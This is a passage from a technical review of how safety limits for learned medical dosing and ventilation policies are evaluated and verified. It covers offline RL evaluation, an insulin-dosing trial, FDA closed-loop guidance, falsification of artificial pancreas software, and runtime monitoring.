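r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the patient's next recorded state, and π(s′) is the treatment the new policy would choose there. The policy's score is the average estimate over the patients' starting states.

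If no patient in state s′ received the treatment π(s′), the records contain no outcome that could correct an error in its estimate, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. Yousuf and colleagues note that this method can overestimate the score of a policy that departs far from the data.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared such scores with results on simulated patients. They trained policies on the records of 11,585 patients, with 13,440 combinations of settings, and tested them on 98 virtual patients in a heart and lung simulator. They calibrated the virtual patients with data from a hospital in Aachen. A policy had to meet three limits: enough oxygen in the blood, not too much carbon dioxide, and a peak pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O.

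T-CQL penalises unfamiliar settings during training instead of using a mask, and the penalty grows with the model's uncertainty about the patient. The earlier methods BCQ and DeepVent also keep the policy close to the data.

| Policy | Score on past records | All limits met in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

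BCQ and DeepVent scored better than the clinicians on past records but met the limits less often in simulation. Of the four policies in the table, DeepVent had the second-best score on the records and the worst result in the simulator. The simulator is also only a model, but unlike past records, it responds to the settings the policy chooses.

T-CQL came first in both tests, but its lead over the clinicians in simulation amounts to 47 patients instead of 43. The clinicians' results also come from treatment patterns in American records, not from doctors treating these virtual patients. Yu and colleagues call their approach "safety-guaranteed", yet it failed to keep within at least one limit more than half the time. A mask could have enforced the pressure limit, because pressure depends on the ventilator settings, but it could not have enforced the limits on blood gases.

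Evaluating the sepsis policies on records has the same weakness. The original policy, with sudden jumps in 35% of patients, had the highest estimated reward. Jia and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and took this as a sign that the policy was effective. But they found the same pattern for the modified policy, which recommended vasopressors much less often. A simpler explanation is that patients who are well enough to need no vasopressor are likely both to match a recommendation of zero and to survive.

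### The right mask for the wrong state

Even a well-designed mask depends on the measurements that describe the patient. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 possible causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Among them are corrupted data, incorrect test results, another patient's results, and values in the wrong unit. The changes to the policy do not address these causes, which the paper leaves to the design of the user interface.

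Some of these errors produce plausible values. A blood lactate of 18 mg/dL equals 2 mmol/L, which is close to normal, but 18 mmol/L indicates extreme illness. If the software reads the first value as the second, a mask based on past records allows the treatments that doctors gave to dying patients. A check for impossible values might not catch the mistake, because a few patients do reach 18 mmol/L.

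Late and missing measurements are harder to avoid, because hospitals don't repeat every blood test every hour. Both ventilation studies fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. The value then looks current but may be hours old, as with a stuck sensor.

Suppose a mask based on a clinical rule blocks vasopressors when average blood pressure is 65 mmHg or higher. If the last recorded pressure is 75 but the patient's pressure has since fallen to 50, the mask blocks the treatment the patient needs. If the recorded pressure is 50 but the patient has recovered to 80, the mask allows a high dose that could be harmful.

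Past records can hide this error because the clinician was not limited to the recorded values. When the pressure fell to 50, the clinician may have noticed and given a vasopressor, but the processed record shows the drug given at a pressure of 75. If this happens often, a mask based on past records will allow vasopressors at 75, and the policy may learn that patients do well on them. Test records prepared in the same way contain the same mistake, so the policy will look sound when tested on them.

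Delays in test results can also make a policy look better informed than it would be on a ward. If a database records a blood test result at the time the nurse took the sample, the evaluation gives the policy the result immediately, although the doctor may have waited an hour for it. A fairer evaluation would give the policy each value only once it became available, along with the age of the value. The mask could then treat old values as missing and leave the decision to the doctor.

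In the workflow that Jia and colleagues propose, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, then makes the final decision. This lets researchers measure how much the policy influences doctors, who may accept a bad recommendation because they trust the machine too much. Doctors may also repeat errors in the electronic record if they rely only on the same record as the policy, but examining the patient can give them a separate source of information.

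### Insulin doses on a hospital ward

Testing a policy on patients can reveal problems that past records hide, if the policy influences treatment. The IntelliLung project's study protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, describes an observational study in several hospitals that leaves treatment decisions to clinicians. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went further and used a learned policy to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients.

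They trained the system on the records of 12,981 patients with type 2 diabetes. Its patient model learned to predict glucose over the next day. Its policy learned by trying doses on the patient model and by imitating the doctors' recorded doses. The imitation was meant to keep doses within a reasonable range, but like a penalty, it makes an unusual dose unlikely without forbidding it.

The patient model was not accurate enough to prove that a dose was safe. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. If it predicts 6.0 mmol/L, an error of that size could put the true level just below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL), the lower end of the target range.

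Wang and colleagues first compared the system's doses with an expert panel's on 40 past cases. The system differed from the panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In a later study with 20 current patients, endocrinologists judged the recommendations at the bedside and adopted 77.5% of them in the second round, clearly more than in the first.

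The final trial included 16 patients and lasted five days. Physicians decided whether to follow each recommendation and followed 90.2% of them. The table compares the first and last 24 hours.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-stick tests | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

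No patient had severely low glucose or ketosis, which can lead to ketoacidosis. The times in the table were measured by continuous glucose monitors, so the evidence of improvement does not come from finger-stick tests alone.

Every patient received the system's recommendations, however, so there was no control group. The hospital had admitted these patients to improve their glucose control, and regular meals and daily attention from specialists might have achieved much of the improvement without the system. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, but the true share of patients who would have one could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence).

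The trial also tested the system and the physicians together. Physicians adopted about nine in ten recommendations, and the ones they did not adopt may have included the most dangerous. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a pump delivered every recommended dose automatically.

Before the trial, Wang and colleagues had tested the system in simulation with random noise and missing data. Such tests don't cover a result filed under the wrong patient's name. The trial patients had no acute illness or recent surgery, so they were easier to treat than patients in intensive care. Physicians also had time to review each dose before a nurse gave it, which an automated pump does not allow.

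## Verifying the limits of a closed-loop medical device

An automated pump has no physician to reject a bad dose, so its manufacturer has to show before sale that the limits in its software work. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes what the agency would like to see. It covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, such as insulin systems and machines that adjust an anaesthetic to brain activity or a drug to blood pressure.

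Manufacturers may replace the document's recommendations with another approach that satisfies the law. The document covers machine learning only briefly. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its training, and how well the training patients represent the intended patients, and that they discuss their test plan with the agency.

### What the FDA recommends

A sensor that is accurate enough for a display may not be accurate enough to control a treatment. The FDA asks manufacturers to measure the sensor's error, delay and drift over the whole range in which the device will use it. Pulse oximeters, for example, can be less accurate at low oxygen levels, where a wrong reading matters most. They also estimate arterial oxygen from a measurement through the skin, so any difference between the reading and the actual arterial level counts as an error even when the sensor works perfectly.

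The manufacturer should also establish how much the response to treatment varies between patients and over time in one patient, and which disturbances to expect, such as meals or other drugs. The tests should cover the worst foreseeable cases. A device can hide a worsening condition by holding its target. For example, if a patient is bleeding internally, the device may keep blood pressure at its target by giving more and more of a drug, so the pressure alarm doesn't sound while the patient gets worse. The device should therefore also display the dose and, if necessary, sound an alarm when the dose rises.

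The guidance suggests limits on the dose, its rate of change, and the total over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. If a limit or rule comes from a clinical study, the manufacturer should check that the software applies it as the study did. Suppose nurses in a study raised a drug's flow by one step every hour while blood pressure stayed low. Software that applies the same rule every five minutes takes twelve steps in the first hour. If the drug needs 20 minutes to act, the software takes four steps before the first has any effect.

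When the device detects a fault, it should switch to a fallback that still lets the user take over. If a sensor disconnects, the device might continue at a preset rate and notify the user, who needs enough time to react and a record of the drug already given. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given in the meantime. If the user injected 1.5 units of insulin during the interruption and the software has no record of it, a cap of 2 units of insulin on board would allow 3.5.

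Many of these situations are too rare or too dangerous to test on people, so the FDA accepts simulation as a supplement to, and sometimes an alternative to, animal or clinical studies. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient, which can reveal delays and hardware faults that a pure simulation leaves out. The agency generally expects the patient model used for testing to differ from the one used for design. If both models assume that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the controller will pass tests that it would fail on a patient whose glucose falls by 75 mg/dL.

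### Binding rules and process standards

Automated glucose controllers also have to meet binding requirements, codified as section 862.1356 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out. They include:

- specifications for the connected monitor and pump, which normally have to belong to device types that the FDA regulates for this purpose;
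- safe treatment when communication is lost and when it returns;
- safe operation when incoming data are outside their specified limits;
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that each control works in the final design;
- a log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections;
- clinical data that represent the intended patients.

The regulation sets no maximum dose and no error bound for the controller. It leaves the FDA to judge whether much of the evidence is appropriate. Its rule about out-of-range data also can't catch a plausible false reading, such as 105 mg/dL when the true level is 65 mg/dL.

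After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 insulin system gives no more than the preset basal insulin, according to Innolitics, and it returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. The regulation also covers software with a narrower task, such as Medtronic's predictive low-glucose algorithm in FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 deals with the development process for closed-loop controllers. Its summary by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013) explicitly includes adaptive and neural network controllers. The table of contents (IEC, 2007) lists equipment specifications, disturbances, controller verification, logging and alarms. The FDA's guidance recommends IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method.

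IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, from planning and requirements to testing and maintenance, and is stricter when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. According to DIN (2016), the German standards body, the first edition of IEC 60601-1-10 referred to IEC 62304, but an amendment removed the reference. A manufacturer can follow both standards carefully and still assume an error bound that is too small, because neither standard's process supplies the true value.

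### What a proof can cover

A claim that a device's limits are "verified" may refer to any of six parts. The table shows what mathematics can establish about each part and what needs measurements, tests or clinical evidence.

| Part | Can be proved | Needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | It always allows some action and keeps the modelled patient safe | It forbids what actually harms patients |
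| Patient model | It has a stated property, such as lower glucose after more insulin | Real patients stay within its ranges |
| Filter code | It applies the rule correctly to every possible input | The device runs the code as expected |
| Timing | Computation finishes within a set time on a known processor | Radio, pump and sensor delays stay within their assumed limits |
| Sensor error bound | The filter is safe if the error is within the bound | The error stays within the bound |
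| Fallback | The software enters it after every listed fault signal | The patient stays safe, and someone responds to the alarm |

The first dosing example shows why the rule and the code need separate proofs. Its rule subtracts 20 mg/dL from the reading for sensor error, then allows at most enough insulin to lower the result to 70. At a reading of 128, it allows (128 − 20 − 70) / 50 = 0.76 units. If the pump delivers insulin in steps of 0.1 and the program rounds to the nearest step, the dose is 0.8 units. A true level of 108 then falls to 68. The proof of the rule is correct, but the program breaks the limit because it rounds up instead of down.

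### Searching for a night that goes wrong

It is difficult to prove that real pump software is safe for a realistic patient model. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues note in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (2015) that the exact methods then available worked mainly for linear systems, while glucose models are nonlinear. They instead used falsification, in which a program simulates the system many times and searches for a run that breaks a rule.

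The program gives each run a robustness score, which measures how close it came to a violation. For the rule that glucose must stay at or above 70 mg/dL, the score is the run's lowest glucose level minus 70. A run with a minimum of 75 scores 5, and one with a minimum of 62 scores −8. An optimisation algorithm can use these scores to choose the next inputs, much as a controller learns from rewards, except that it seeks lower scores.

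The controller in this study calculated the insulin dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, with a correction for insulin on board. The simulated night lasted 12 hours. The search varied about 130 numbers: the size and time of dinner and a snack, the user's boluses, and a sensor error of up to 20 mg/dL in either direction for each reading.

| Rule (glucose in mg/dL) | Result | Closest or worst run reported |
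|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | no violation found | 75 |
| Never above 350 | violated | 472 |
| No insulin from the controller at 90 or below | violated | not given |
| No higher than 200 around waking | no violation found | 180 |
| Not at 240 or above for three hours | violated | not given |
| Not at 70 or below for two and a half hours | no violation found | 85 or below for that long |

The program found each violation within about 90 seconds, while the searches that found none took almost an hour each. Cameron and colleagues warn that such a search gives very weak mathematical guarantees, because there may be a dangerous night that the program never tried.

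The results also depend on the ranges tested. As printed, the user's bolus was at most 0.01 units per gram of carbohydrate, so a dinner with 150 grams of carbohydrate came with at most 1.5 units. High glucose is unsurprising with so little insulin, and the search for low glucose did not include the obvious danger of a meal bolus that is too large.

### Eight violations in ten properties

In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues searched wider ranges and ran the actual control software, about 900 lines of code, in the simulation. An earlier version of the software had already done well in clinical trials. The software forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, stops the pump if the forecast is 80 mg/dL or lower, and can add insulin if it is 150 or higher. It also limits how long the pump may stay off.

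The search found violations of eight of the ten properties. In the runs it found:

- the software resumed basal insulin while glucose was below 70, although the limits on stopping time had not run out;
- the pump was off for less than half the time that glucose was low;
- the pump stopped for five minutes when glucose was around 400;
- automation caused a low on a night when the same simulated person, with the same meals and boluses, would have stayed above 80 without it.

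Some of the violations are less serious. One property concerned whether the software could add insulin and then stop the pump within half an hour, which is undesirable but not in itself unsafe. The long periods of high glucose came mainly from a meal bolus that was too small, which the software did not make up for.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues name the pattern of sensor noise as the most important cause. If one reading is 20 mg/dL too low and the next, five minutes later, is 20 mg/dL too high, steady glucose appears to rise by 8 mg/dL per minute. Extending that trend for 30 minutes adds 240 mg/dL to the forecast. The software's Kalman filter smooths out part of the false trend, but enough remained to restart insulin while glucose was low.

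A real monitor's errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so some of these patterns may hardly ever occur. The researchers say they need realistic noise and an estimate of how likely each violation is before they decide which to fix. The search also left out realistic faults. It picked the roughly 120 sensor errors at random, so it had practically no chance of testing a monitor that always reads too high. It also excluded errors above 20 mg/dL, which approved monitors sometimes make.

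In 750 simulations, the search never made the software add insulin at a true glucose level of 80 or below, though it came close, with extra insulin at about 90. If the simulations were independent random samples, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.4% (at 95% confidence), and this figure applies only to nights drawn in the same way. The patient model also lacks the body's own defences against low glucose, so it may be least accurate when glucose is low, which is when a violation would be most dangerous.

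One proposed fix is to require a minimum glucose level before insulin resumes. With sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL, the minimum reading has to be 90 to ensure a true level of 70. The paper proposes such changes but does not test them.

A formal proof can cover every combination of inputs in a range, including a constant bias, if the model is simple enough. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) applies formal verification to a controller that only switches between preset insulin rates according to the glucose level. It uses the same family of patient models as the two searches, but its controller is much simpler than the 900 lines of software.

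### When the glucose model has learned the wrong lesson

A learned glucose model can predict well and still get the effect of a dose wrong. People take large boluses with large meals, so in their records a large dose often comes just before high glucose. A network trained on these records may learn that more insulin raises glucose.

Suppose a network forecasts glucose after a dose of u units as

150 − 30u + 40 · max(0, u − 1).

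Suppose a glucose model predicts 120 mg/dL after one unit of insulin, 130 after two and 140 after three. A filter that requires a forecast of at least 125 would block one unit and allow three. If glucose starts at 150 and each unit actually lowers it by 30, three units would bring it to 60.

*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) checks whether several networks obey the rule that more insulin must lower predicted glucose. Its method, range propagation, calculates limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs instead of testing one input at a time. In the example, it would find that an extra unit of insulin changes the forecast by anything from −30 to +10 mg/dL, and the positive end of that range reveals the fault.

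Networks trained the standard way on real patient data broke the rule despite high accuracy. Kushner and colleagues trained networks that obeyed it, with little loss of accuracy. Obeying the rule is necessary for a dosing model but far from sufficient. A network that predicts a fall of 1 mg/dL per unit of insulin also obeys it, and a filter that relied on that network would allow enormous doses.

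*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* constrains a neural network's output during use. Its method divides the possible states into regions and uses a trusted model to calculate limits on the output in each one. This keeps the output close to the trusted model's, which helps only if that model is right. One of the paper's three test cases is an artificial pancreas.

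*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) proposes a controller that allows for uncertain forecasts. Its networks predict average glucose as well as a low and a high quantile, levels that glucose should fall below or rise above, respectively, only in a chosen share of cases. An optimisation program looks for a dose that keeps the average close to the target and both quantiles within safe limits. The evaluation used data from 17 patients over 40 nights each, as well as virtual patients.

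If the forecasts are too uncertain, there may be no dose that qualifies, just as no forecast could satisfy the wide margins for children with type 1 diabetes. Dutta and colleagues discuss how to handle such cases. Because the quantiles come from past data, they also offer no protection when a patient's response changes in a way that does not appear in that data.

### Monitoring the model during use

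Tests before sale can't cover every patient, so the device should also check during use whether the verified model still fits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) adds this check to reinforcement learning. The designer proves which actions are safe in a model, and during use a monitor compares each observed change with those the model permits. While the observed changes fit the model, the learner may choose only actions proven safe. When they don't fit, the proof no longer applies, so the learner stops pursuing its usual goal and tries to return to conditions the model covers.

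Fulton and Platzer demonstrated this in a simple simulation of a car that keeps its distance from the one in front. Trying out actions on a patient after the model has failed would be much harder to justify, and a prepared fallback and an alarm are safer.

Under the model in the dosing example, one unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL and the sensor is off by at most 20. If the monitor shows 300 before the first dose, the true level is at least 280. After one unit it is at least 230, so the next reading should be at least 210. After a second unit, the reading should be at least 160.

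The table compares three patients whose true response or sensor differs, assuming that each dose has taken full effect and that nothing else changes glucose.

| Patient and sensor | Reading before | After one unit | After two units | True level after two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled, accurate sensor | 300 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Glucose falls by 75 per unit, accurate sensor | 300 | 225 | 150 | 150 |
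| As modelled, sensor always 40 too high | 300 | 250 | 200 | 160 |

The sensitive patient's response to the first dose violates the model's assumption, but the reading of 225 is above 210, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. It raises one only after the second dose, when the reading of 150 is below 160. A larger allowance for sensor error would delay the alarm further. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a patient more sensitive than assumed, a sensor error beyond its bound, or exercise.

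The biased sensor never sets off the alarm, because its readings are identical to those in the first row. The lack of an alarm shows only that some patient and some sensor error within the assumed limits could have produced the readings, not that they did.

### Retraining behind a fixed filter

If a filter's proof holds for any controller, a manufacturer could in principle retrain the learned part without repeating the proof. Such retraining would suit a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the FDA agree on future changes in advance. Under the agency's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new submission.

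If a separate component caps each automatic dose and the insulin on board, the plan could keep that component fixed, allow the policy to be retrained, and focus the new tests on how well the policy controls glucose. A manufacturer could reasonably argue for this approach, but the component covers only part of what can go wrong.

A policy that never requests insulin satisfies every upper limit on the dose, but its user develops ketoacidosis. The tests after retraining therefore have to check for underdosing as well as overdosing.

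Retraining can also change how often the device relies on the filter. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is too high by more than the assumed bound, and a maximum dose based on such a reading can cause low blood sugar. A policy that requests the maximum dose ten times a year will do so on such a reading about once a century. If the retrained policy requests it 1,000 times a year, this will happen about once a year, although the filter and the sensor are unchanged. The plan should therefore limit how often the filter intervenes or the policy requests the largest dose the filter allows.

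The argument fails if the filter uses a learned forecasting model and the manufacturer retrains that model too. The filter's code may be the same, but its limits now depend on a different patient model, which needs its own verification. A change control plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. Extending an adult system to young children would require clinical evidence about children, regardless of what has been proved about the filter.
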